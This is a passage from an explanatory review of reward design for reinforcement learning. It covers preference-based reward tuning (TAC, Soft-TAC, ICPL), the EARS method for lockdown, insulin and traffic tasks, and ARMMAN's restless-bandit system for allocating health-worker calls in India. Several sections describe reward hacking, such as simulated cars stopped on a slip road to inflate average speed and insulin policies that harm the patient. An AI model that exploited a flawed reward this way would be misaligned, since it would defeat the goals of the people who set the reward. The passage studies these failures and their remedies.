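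Even a correct reward may give the learner too little guidance. If this happens, Shi and Knox suggest adding shaping terms based on variables further up the causal graph, such as traffic. But a traveller would be unlikely to know whether a policy was failing because of the reward or for some other reason.

Shi and Knox present their process as a foundation for an interactive system that people without expertise in reinforcement learning could use. They report no experiments, whether with experts, non-experts or simulated users, and they did not train a policy on a reward that the process produced.

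Some evidence suggests that people can answer well-chosen questions of this type. In a study for *CRED* (2026), another method that selects informative comparisons, participants answered six questions per task. On a task with a robot at a table, the resulting rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing questions. But the instructions told participants what to value, so they didn't have to work out their own priorities.

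### Measuring agreement with a person

Preference labels can also help someone who is writing a reward by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far a reward ranks trajectories as a person does:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

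*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number that tie only for the person. Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example with a self-driving car. A successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time returns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs of options and differs on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

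The example also shows the weakness of giving every pair the same importance, as TAC does. The score of 0.67 sounds fairly good even though the only mismatched pair determines whether a dangerous car goes on the road.

Its main advantage is speed. It requires no training run, so a designer can change a weight and see the effect at once. It is unaffected by changes that don't matter, such as doubling every reward. It also needs few trajectories. In the food-and-water task, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

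In a first study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of finished rewards for that task. When they could see TAC, 93% of their picks were the reward that trained better policies, compared with 65% when they could see only the rewards. The task score, not a person, produced the "expert" ranking they had to match.

### Specialists tuning a reward with TAC

Researchers at Sony AI set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Participants tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft gently between two flags. All 11 participants used reinforcement learning at work or in research and had a master's degree or a doctorate. They watched 15 pairs of video clips that showed which landings a "domain expert" preferred, and tried to find weights that matched those preferences. Every participant could see the return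 of each clip under their current weights, and six of them also saw TAC.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average landing success of trained policies | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Average workload rating | 2.81 | 4.07 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in success was barely statistically significant, and individual results varied widely. Without TAC, one participant's reward led to 99% success and the other four led to 0%. With TAC, three participants' rewards led to at least 99% success, and the others led to 60%, 17% and 0%.

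TAC measures how well a reward states the goal, so a fairly high score did not guarantee that the reward would guide the learner well. One participant without TAC feedback wrote a reward that scored 0.68, but the policy trained on it never landed successfully. Another participant's reward scored 0.64, and its policy landed 99% of the time. A third reward, which scored 0.73, gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranked the clips well, but its policy landed on the pad in only 17% of attempts, probably because it got so little feedback while learning.

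Tuning was also laborious. The number of adjustments ranged from 5 to 89 and was not much lower with TAC.

These participants were specialists, and the domain expert was one of the researchers. The study therefore shows that TAC can help people who already know how to design rewards, but not whether a clinician or a building manager could use it to tune eight weights.

### Letting a program maximise TAC

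The Sony AI researchers next removed the manual tuning. A program can't easily maximise TAC itself, because the count of agreeing pairs stays the same under most small changes to a weight and then suddenly jumps. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } \; y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(A) - G(B))\big)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person prefers trajectory A and −1 if they prefer B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. Because the rise is smooth, a program can calculate whether a small change in a weight raises the average, so it can adjust the weights to bring the average as close to 1 as possible.

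Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry fit mainly in how it penalizes a reward that contradicts a person's answer. Suppose someone prefers A, but the current reward gives B a return that is higher by 5. The Bradley–Terry penalty is about 5, and it rises to about 10 if the gap grows to 10, so a single wrong label can change the weights a lot. The Soft-TAC penalty (with α = 1) is practically 2 in both cases, so the label has very little effect on the weights. The researchers prove that, for very large α, wrong labels don't change the best reward as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. The drawback is that a correct label also has little effect when the reward strongly contradicts it.

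They compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry fit | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: landing success | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, a robot arm: return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot: return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, a racing game: lap time in seconds (lower is better) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

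Soft-TAC was ahead on all four, but only the difference in lap times was statistically significant. On the first three tasks, both methods fell well short of the reference reward. For Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC used the researcher's 148 preference labels and did about as well as the specialists guided by TAC, so people may be better off comparing videos than tuning weights.

In the racing game, Soft-TAC learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the researchers kept the other weights of their default reward fixed. The labels for speed came automatically from lap times. Soft-TAC set the progress weight at 7.0. The Bradley–Terry fit set it at 0.5 because pairs that the reward couldn't match cancelled out the other pairs.

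In a second racing test, which relied more on human judgement, people ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid. From 118 pairs, Soft-TAC produced an aggressive policy that attempted many more overtakes and had more collisions, and a timid policy that kept its distance and finished further back. The aggressive policy did not finish significantly higher than one trained on the default reward.

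### Picking the best and worst behaviour

Learning a reward from comparisons alone can take thousands of labels because the program starts with no information about the task, whereas a language model usually has some. *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with a search like Eureka's.

A language model writes six reward programs from a task description and the environment's code, and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the programs for those two policies, records of how the programs' components changed during training, and a description of how the best programs have changed from round to round. It then writes six new programs. After five rounds, the person chooses among the policies picked as best in each round.

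This amounts to 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five, so five rounds take 45. The final choice takes another four.

Yu and colleagues first used the benchmark's task score to pick the best and worst policies on nine simulated robot tasks. They compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward from comparisons without a language model. Even with 15,000 comparisons, those methods matched ICPL on the two easiest tasks and did worse on the other seven. ICPL also did about as well as Eureka, although it gave the language model only the information about which policies were best and worst, not their scores. All these figures come from the best of five searches, so a single search would probably do worse.

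The researchers then recruited seven volunteers who had never seen the tasks. Five of them worked on the standard tasks. The table compares their results with those of the simulated judge and of a search that generated the same number of rewards without feedback.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated judge | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (closer to 0 is better) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
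| Four-legged robot | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues report that feedback from the volunteers improved results by an average of 18.4% over no feedback, compared with 27.4% for feedback from the simulated judge. More than half of the volunteers' average improvement comes from the quadcopter, where results varied between searches by more than ten times the size of the gain. On the other four tasks, the average improvement was about 9%, and for the humanoid and the Allegro hand it was only about 1%. Such methods evidently work less well with real people than tests with simulated users suggest.

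The other two volunteers tried to make a humanoid jump like a real person, a task with no obvious score. Most policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, and a search that tested only for leaving the ground would probably have kept this kind of jump. In the first round, one volunteer instead chose a policy that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump from searches without feedback. All 20 compared the same videos chosen from the two methods, so the vote shows that this search went well but not how often other searches would.

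People can use ICPL without a task score, a formula or any knowledge of reinforcement learning. But the volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained, and, as with RDA, the videos have to show what matters. The researchers left out one task, in which a robot dog followed random commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it was obeying. A clinician watching a simulated patient would have the same difficulty and would need charts of blood pressure or blood sugar instead.

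## EARS: pandemic rules and insulin dosing without trial runs

A city can't try eight lockdown policies to compare them, and a good simulator may not exist. EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill presented in September 2026, produces a reward function without running a policy, even in a simulator. A language model proposes the quantities that matter, a judge compares made-up outcomes, and a program uses those comparisons to calculate a weight for each quantity.

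The EARS researchers tested it on three simulated tasks:

- **Lockdown rules.** Each day for 192 days, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID-19 restrictions, which has five stages.
- **Insulin dosing.** Every five minutes for 20 days, the policy decides how much insulin to give a person with diabetes.
- **Motorway traffic.** The policy controls the acceleration of up to ten self-driving cars that join a motorway among human drivers.

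The EARS paper describes the patient as having type 2 diabetes, but the simulator models type 1, in which the body makes little or no insulin. A clinician would set quite different goals for the two conditions.

### What plausible but wrong rewards did on these tasks

The tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a study of reward hacking by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They defined an intended reward for each task, trained policies on a plausible substitute, and scored the policies by the intended reward. They tried seven substitutes on these three tasks, and with five of them, the policies did worse by the intended reward as they became more capable.

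In the traffic task, the intended reward penalised long journeys and the substitute rewarded a high average speed. Policies with small neural networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, so they never finished their journeys. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake.

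In the lockdown task, the substitute reward covered health and the economy but left out the political consequences of restrictions. The larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by tightening the rules early, but this meant imposing them when the public could see little sign of infection.

The insulin example is less clear-cut because the correct reward depends on whose goal it should reflect. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford much treatment, so the intended reward was the lowest cost and the substitute was the lowest health risk. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swapped the two rewards, making health the goal and cost the flawed substitute.

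Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the trained policies with an ordinary policy for each task, such as a model of how people drive. The table gives the median return under the intended reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary policy | Trained on the substitute | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown rules | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
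| Motorway traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |

Keeping the ordinary policy would have been much better than optimising the substitute reward. Yet in each task, the substitute was positively correlated with the intended reward under the ordinary policy. On a normal motorway, for example, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The correlation failed only when training found situations that human drivers almost never create.

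One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the ordinary one. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised policies for reaching situations that the ordinary policy rarely reaches, and the best versions of this penalty beat the ordinary policy on all three tasks. Penalising unusual actions worked less well. With insulin, a slightly smaller dose looks normal at each step, but over days the smaller doses take blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

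*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes another remedy, which is to correct a person's flawed reward. The method trains a policy on that reward, and a judge compares the policy's trajectories with those of an existing policy. The method uses these preference labels to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward where it was too high, then repeats the cycle. After the first round of labels, no other method did significantly better on any of the three tasks. But every round requires training a new policy and collecting trajectories from it, and EARS is an attempt to avoid both steps.

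### The six target rewards

The experiments test how well EARS recovers a hidden formula, the *target reward*. Each task has two targets that represent people with different priorities, both taken from Pan and colleagues' work.

For lockdown rules, the first target gives each day the reward

$$r = -10\,C - 10\,P - 0.1\,S - 0.02\,D$$

*C* is the share of the population that is critically ill. *S* is the severity of the restrictions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full lockdown), and *D* is how many stages the restrictions changed by that day. *P* is the political cost, which applies only on days when the rules become stricter. It is 0 if at least 0.5% of the population was infected, critically ill or dead the day before. Below that threshold, it rises with the square of the shortfall, so it is 0.25 at 0.25% and 1 at 0%.

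Tightening the rules once when nobody is ill therefore incurs a 10-point penalty, the same as 100 days of full lockdown. The second target is the same formula without *P*. It still penalises strict rules, but according to the reward-repair paper, a policy trained without the political cost keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

For insulin, one target is mainly about health. It uses a standard risk curve that is lowest at a blood sugar of about 139 milligrams per decilitre and steeper on the low side. The penalty is about 25 points for a reading of 70 and about 18 for a reading of 250, with a small added penalty for using insulin. The other target measures cost in dollars. It counts 32 cents for each unit of insulin and about 13 cents for every five minutes with blood sugar below 70, to represent emergency care. High blood sugar adds no cost unless the patient dies. Both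 targets subtract ten trillion points for a death.

There are two targets for traffic. One rewards all vehicles for driving near a set speed and penalizes following too closely and jerky driving. The other is average speed alone, the same formula that left cars stranded on the slip road.

### Choosing what to measure

EARS's first stage turns a task description and a list of what the policy can observe into a few *features*, the terms that will make up the reward. It does this through a scripted conversation between two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One plays a stakeholder and the other a facilitator who asks the questions.

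The stakeholder model first lists objectives. The two models then drop any that can't be calculated from the observations. For example, if the simulator reports infections but not unemployment, an objective about jobs must be dropped or expressed through something the simulator does report. The models write a short program for each remaining objective, and nobody sets the number of features in advance.

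Each feature also needs a range. The stakeholder model gives the lowest and highest value for one step, and another call to the language model converts these into a range for the whole run. If the share of critically ill people can range from 0 to 1 each day, its total over 192 days can range from 0 to 192. Features that don't add up over time, such as whether the patient died, keep their original range.

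The lockdown simulator outputs 312 numbers at each step, and the insulin simulator outputs 96. When the researchers skipped the conversation and used these raw observations as features, agreement between the learned rewards and the targets collapsed, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Target | Features from the conversation | Raw observations |
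|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with political cost | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Lockdown, without political cost | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Insulin, health | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.71 | 0.07 |

According to the researchers, most raw observations are irrelevant to the goal, but the program wastes questions on them because its estimates of their weights are also uncertain.

### Comparing runs that never happened

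In the second stage, EARS has a judge compare *imagined trajectories*. Each is only a list of totals, one for each feature, drawn at random from the ranges. It contains no sequence of days, and nothing guarantees that any set of rules could produce it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes an earlier method that also uses questions about invented behaviour, but that method first needs a model, trained on recorded data, of how one situation leads to the next. EARS needs no such model, but the trajectories it shows the judge may be physically impossible.

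The two trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, and the other features are set to zero. The researchers chose this rule because they expected such pairs to be easier to judge.

Suppose the stakeholder and facilitator models have settled on critical illness and the severity of restrictions, among other features, and EARS draws these two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
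| Critically ill, average per day | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Critically ill, total over 192 days | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Severity, average per day | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Severity, total over 192 days | 48 | 144 |
| Return under the target without political cost | −14.4 | −19.2 |

The target prefers plan A. The program never sees the returns, only the answer, but the answer narrows down the weights. Let *k* be the weight on illness divided by the weight on severity. Plan A is better if

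$$0.96k + 48 < 0.48k + 144$$

which means that *k* is below 200. Next, EARS might offer plan C, which has as little illness as plan B and an average severity of only 0.45, for a total of 86.4. Its return under the target is −13.4, so the judge prefers C to A, and *k* must be above 80. The true value is 100. A pair that would tie at *k* = 300 would now be useless, because every value still in play gives the same answer.

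EARS therefore looks for the pair on which the remaining candidates differ most. If all answers are assumed to be correct, it checks whether any weights consistent with the answers so far would reverse the ranking. If answers may be wrong, it trains ten small neural networks on them and picks the pair for which their predictions differ most. It then fits one weight per feature with the Bradley–Terry model.

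Picking pairs at random would work badly here. With a range of 0 to 192 for critical illness, the average imagined pandemic has half the population critically ill every day. Even the strictest lockdown lowers the score by only 19.2 points over the whole run, as much as an illness total of 1.92. If two plans differ by more than that in illness, lockdown severity can't change which one is better. Only about 2% of random pairs are closer than that, so the program could learn very little from the other 98% about the trade-off a health ministry would face.

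The ranges also make it hard for a person to judge the outcomes. A public health planner can say, with difficulty, whether avoiding a quarter of a per cent more critical illness is worth months of stricter rules, but has never thought about choosing between 40% and 60% of the population being critically ill for six months.

### Results with a formula as the judge

In one set of tests, the answers came from the target reward itself. EARS received either 1,000 answers without errors or 2,000 with some errors. With the 2,000 answers, it scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the four lockdown and insulin targets and 0.90 on average traffic speed.

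These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The targets are formulas for real simulator steps, so they can't score an imagined list of totals. The researchers therefore built a stand-in that scores EARS's features, and fitted it to rank the evaluation trajectories as the target did. EARS learned from the stand-in's answers, so its training data already contained information about the trajectories on which it was later tested.

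The researchers also compared EARS with two methods that learn from real simulator trajectories. EARS needed far fewer labels than one and did about as well as the other or better. These results favor EARS as a whole, but they don't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones, because the other methods trained neural networks on raw observations, while EARS fitted a few weights to features that a language model had already chosen.

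A person would also have to make many comparisons. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 would take more than eight hours and 2,000 almost 17.

### Asking a language model for the reward directly

The obvious alternative is to describe the goal to a language model and ask it for a reward function. This skips Eureka's rounds of training and revision, so the first draft has to be good enough. Yang and colleagues use a similar baseline in robotics and describe it as relying only on "semantic correlations", meaning what the model can infer from the words in the task description and code.

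EARS tested the language model with three amounts of information. Given only the task and the list of observations, the model scored −0.08 on lockdowns with political cost, 0.16 on insulin for health and −0.20 on insulin for cost. These low scores are not surprising, since nothing in that information indicated which target was meant. The model scored 0.67 on average traffic speed, a fairly natural guess.

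They then added one of two descriptions of the target. The *realistic* description is meant to resemble what a careful person might write. For lockdowns, its goals are few critical cases, restrictions as loose as is safe, no flip-flopping, and great reluctance to tighten the rules when infections are low. The *detailed* description includes exact tradeoffs between the terms. For example, a rise of one percentage point in critical illness is as bad as going from no restrictions to a full lockdown.

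In these tests EARS used the same descriptions. Gemini judged each pair three times based on the description, and EARS used the majority answer. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Target | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with political cost | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Lockdown, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
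| Insulin, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct prompting worked well for the average-speed target, which is a single term, and for the cost of insulin, which is little more than a sum of charges. On the three more complicated targets it never scored above 0.27. Its average over the six targets barely changed, from 0.43 with the realistic descriptions to 0.44 with the detailed ones. The average for EARS rose from 0.50 to 0.67, so its judge made better use of the exchange rates.

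EARS scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons, but most of the gaps are small given only three runs. It was far ahead on insulin dosing for health with both descriptions, and on lockdowns with political cost when given the detailed description. Direct prompting was clearly ahead on the complicated traffic target with the realistic description.

### Where the descriptions fall short

The two lockdown targets differ only in whether they include a political cost, and every method did much worse when it was included. Both descriptions mention the cost, but neither gives the 0.5% threshold, and the realistic one doesn't indicate how large the cost is. A reader told to be "very hesitant" about tightening would be unlikely to guess that one such step can be as bad as 100 days of full lockdown.

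EARS's features probably did not cause the low score. When the formula supplied the answers, EARS reached 0.73 on this target, so its features could express most of what mattered. The score fell to −0.43 when a language model supplied the answers after reading the realistic description. The comparisons recovered the language model's judgments, but those judgments were based on a wrong interpretation of the target.

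Something similar may have happened with traffic. In the realistic description, safety is "the absolute baseline", but the formula gives unsafe gaps only a tenth of the weight it gives speed, and a step with a crash earns 0, which is more than a step of slow, jerky driving can earn. A judge who took the description seriously would disagree with the target, and so would most road users. This can't be the whole explanation, because EARS reached only 0.20 even with the detailed description, which includes both facts.

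The average-speed target has the opposite problem. Its realistic description is of a road on which no cars are stuck or crawling along. EARS scored 0.95 with this description, so it closely matched the target formula. But in Pan and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on that formula learned to leave cars stuck on the slip road, which a traffic planner who had written the description would want to avoid.

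### How close EARS is to practical use

EARS states that the version with a written description and a language model as judge "requires no human in the loop and is readily practical". It is easy to run because the calculations fit on an ordinary processor. The main expense is calls to the language model, which run into the thousands if it judges 1,000 pairs three times each. At this stage, a practitioner needs only a description of the task, a list of observable quantities and a statement of priorities, with no simulator, reward code or task score.

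It is unknown whether practitioners can write suitable descriptions, because the researchers derived theirs from the target rewards. For the detailed version, a language model described the target reward's code in words. For the realistic version, a language model filled in a template from a summary of the target. A health planner has no formula to summarise and may not have settled the trade-offs. One of the insulin descriptions concludes, "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." This accurately summarises the target, but few clinicians would write it.

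No person judged any of the pairs either. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a study with domain experts, partly to find out whether people can reason about trajectories that could never happen. The reward-repair study also used simulated labels on these tasks, on the grounds that enough expert labels would be "prohibitively costly".

Finally, the researchers did not train a policy on any reward that EARS produced. They give several reasons for measuring TAC instead:

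- Training a policy on these tasks is expensive, and finding the best possible one is out of reach because the runs are so long and the situations so varied.
- TAC checks how a reward ranks good, mediocre and bad trajectories, while a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest.
- Their aim was a reward that states the goal correctly, which is not the same as one that trains well.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* supports this approach. If a policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, its behaviour can't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Good behaviour in one environment is also weak evidence of what the same reward would encourage in a slightly different one.

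But training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward ranks highest, and a reward can order a thousand ordinary runs correctly while giving its top score to an absurd one that isn't among them. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the substitute and intended rewards were strongly correlated across whole trajectories. A high TAC also doesn't guarantee that a reward is easy to learn from.

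Training new policies is the usual way to find such faults. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that a learned reward can fail when a new policy trains on it, even if the policy trained alongside it behaved well. Training new policies on these three tasks takes a lot of resources, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did it for all three in the reward-repair study. They found that small changes in a reward could greatly change the policy's performance. Their repaired rewards for lockdowns and traffic still worked when they trained policies for longer, but longer training on the insulin reward eventually made the policy worse for the patient.

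## Allocating health workers' calls in India

Unlike the lockdown and insulin experiments, this case involves a real organisation, the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. In 2022, ARMMAN began using a restless bandit, a model with a very simple reward function, to decide which women its health workers should telephone. Researchers have since tried to let planners change that reward function by writing a sentence.

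ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message every week until the child is one year old. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Some don't see why they should keep listening, and others have unreliable access to a phone. A call from a health worker can help with both problems, but the workers can make only a few hundred calls a week and the programme has many thousands of women.

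### Who benefits most from a call

Choosing which mothers to call is a bandit problem, like ORSO's choice of which reward to train with next. Each mother corresponds to a slot machine, and calling her corresponds to playing it. The problem is a *restless bandit* because mothers change from week to week whether or not anyone calls them.

A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each mother has four probabilities of being engaged the next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. A program estimates these probabilities from the past behaviour of similar women, using details such as age, income and education. The reward is 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 otherwise.

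Here are three invented mothers:

| Mother | This week | Chance of being engaged next week, no call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engaged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | Not engaged | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | Not engaged | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

C is the most likely to stop listening for good, but a call would barely help her. B should get the call.

The benefit to B can also last beyond next week. Suppose that once she is engaged, she stays engaged from one week to the next with probability 0.8. If she isn't engaged, the probability is only 0.1. The head start from a call therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 each week, and the total benefit is

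$$0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7} = 1$$

One call to B brings one extra week of engagement on average.

The *Whittle index*, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, measures this benefit using a hypothetical subsidy that the planner earns for every week in which nobody calls B. The index is the subsidy at which calling her and leaving her alone are equally good. Calling her is better if the subsidy is smaller than this and worse if it is larger. B's index is 1, ignoring discounting.

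Computing the best plan for all the mothers together is not feasible, since even 20 mothers with two states each have more than a million combinations. Instead, the program calculates each mother's index separately. Every week, it ranks the mothers by index and sends the top of the list to the health workers. This method doesn't guarantee the best possible plan, but it is standard for restless bandits.

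### Results with a fixed reward

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the first trial, which began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. ARMMAN initiated no health worker calls to one group. In each of the other two, health workers called about 225 women a week for seven weeks. The women were chosen by Whittle index in one group and by date of enrolment in the other. The health workers didn't know which group a woman belonged to.

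Engagement fell in all three groups, so the researchers added up the weekly losses. Calls chosen by index reduced the total loss by 32% compared with no calls, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect. Calls made in order of enrolment reduced it by only 5%, which could easily be chance. The health workers made the same number of calls in both groups, so the index probably made the difference, although comparing the two groups directly gave weaker evidence (a difference that would arise by chance about 10% of the time).

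A second trial, with 9,000 women, tested a better way to estimate the probabilities. The original approach trains a model to predict behaviour accurately and then calculates the indices. *Decision-focused learning* trains the model to produce good choices of whom to call, so errors about women whom nobody would call anyway matter little. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 weeks of this loss, nearly a third, and the original approach prevented 181, about a tenth. The original approach had done much better in the first trial, so a single trial does not reliably show how well such a system will work.

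ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

All these results measure listening, which is only a stand-in for health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects on health behaviour in a randomised trial with 34,453 women. Each woman received at most one call. In the eight weeks after the calls, listening rose by 3.6% among the women chosen for calls and fell by 8.5% among similar women in the control group. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group each woman had been in asked women from both groups about their health.

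In the first two of the trial's three cohorts, 31% of the women who were called were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24% of the control group. For iron pills, the figures were 28% and 23%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

Dasgupta and colleagues also report that women who received calls knew more about their baby's birth weight, but their figures don't support this. About 99% of both groups said they knew the weight. The groups differed on a follow-up question, for which the correct answers were "2.5" or "more than 2.5" (presumably kilograms). A mother who accurately reported a lower weight would have been marked wrong.

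The groups did not clearly differ on the other 19 reported questions, and the third cohort showed no significant effect. With 22 questions, one apparent success at the usual 5% threshold would be unsurprising even if the calls had no effect. The called group also included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, while the control group had no such filter. The researchers matched women by Whittle index, but women who answer their phones may differ in other ways. There is good evidence that the calls improve listening, but only weak evidence that they improve health.

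Some of ARMMAN's expertise went into rules outside the reward, and a planner can state such rules without knowing anything about rewards. The organisation discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening hadn't changed, so the system never selects anyone twice. It also skips women who haven't answered a message in the past four weeks, because their numbers may no longer work.

### From a sentence to a reward

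The fixed reward values every woman's engagement equally. When ARMMAN wants to favour a group, perhaps because the women are at higher risk or because the programme is expanding into a new region, someone has to rewrite the reward. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a language model rewrite it.

Their system follows the same generate-and-revise loop as Eureka but doesn't need a task score:

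1. A planner writes a request, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution."
2. The language model, an early version of Google's Gemini Pro, receives the request and a list of features, including age, income, education, language and who owns the phone. It writes two candidate rewards as code.
3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and simulates the resulting calls.
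4. It calculates what share of all engaged weeks came from each group of women.
5. The language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that best fits the request. This candidate becomes an example for the next round.

In one run with the request above, the first candidate favoured the three oldest age bands and the second favoured the two oldest. Women in the oldest band accounted for 28% of engaged weeks under the first candidate and 32% under the second, so the model chose the second. A planner could read these figures and overrule the choice. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor the figures in any real use.

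The researchers tested the system in simulations that each drew 48 mothers from the anonymised records of 7,668. They wrote 16 requests and gave each a hidden "true" reward, which acted as a simulated planner. Two examples compare the system's final rewards with the true ones. In the formulas, *s* is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 if not.

| Request | True reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
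| Slightly focus on the oldest | 0.1*s* + 2*s* if in the oldest age band | *s* + 0.2*s* if in the oldest age band |
| Slightly favour women with technical difficulties in reaching the phone | 0.1*s* + 2*s* if the phone belongs to her husband or family | 0.1*s* + 2*s* if the phone belongs to her husband and she has one of three listed affiliations |

In the first example, the true reward is 2.1 for an engaged week from one of the oldest women and 0.1 for one from anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. The generated reward has a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Most planners who wrote "slightly" would probably prefer the generated reward, so the hidden formulas are a questionable standard for what a planner wants.

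The researchers scored each policy by its return under the true reward, on a scale where 0 matches calling women at random and 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward. The system averaged 0.93 over the 16 requests (0.92 when calculated from the detailed results), compared with 0.57 for the fixed reward. Without feedback from simulations, the system scored 0.87. The feedback clearly helped on eight requests.

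The fixed reward was a weak baseline because it ignored the request. The language model also had a large hint in its instructions, which included a worked example for a different request. The reward in that example was 0.1*s*, plus 2*s* for women who were both old and rich. All 16 true rewards had this form and these two weights. The model often had to work out only which features to include, so the test is weak evidence of whether it can choose weights.

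The model had particular trouble with the request about technical difficulties, labelled "technically challenged". Only about 6% of the features in its rewards also appeared in the true reward. In one run, it chose a reward that favoured women aged 30 or under, Gujarati speakers and women who used a family member's phone. Yet the policies for this request scored 0.92 on average. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found other features correlated with phone ownership, and they blame the mismatch on the request's vague wording.

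Vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Another request, which had the same true reward, was simply to favour women who don't own their phone. Only 11% of the model's features matched, but its policies scored 0.97. The model may have written "the phone is not the woman's own", which means the same thing but uses a different item from the feature list. If so, counting matching features makes the system look worse than it was. The policy score can make it look better than it was, because a high average can hide a bonus for Gujarati speakers that nobody requested.

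### When one request contains several objectives

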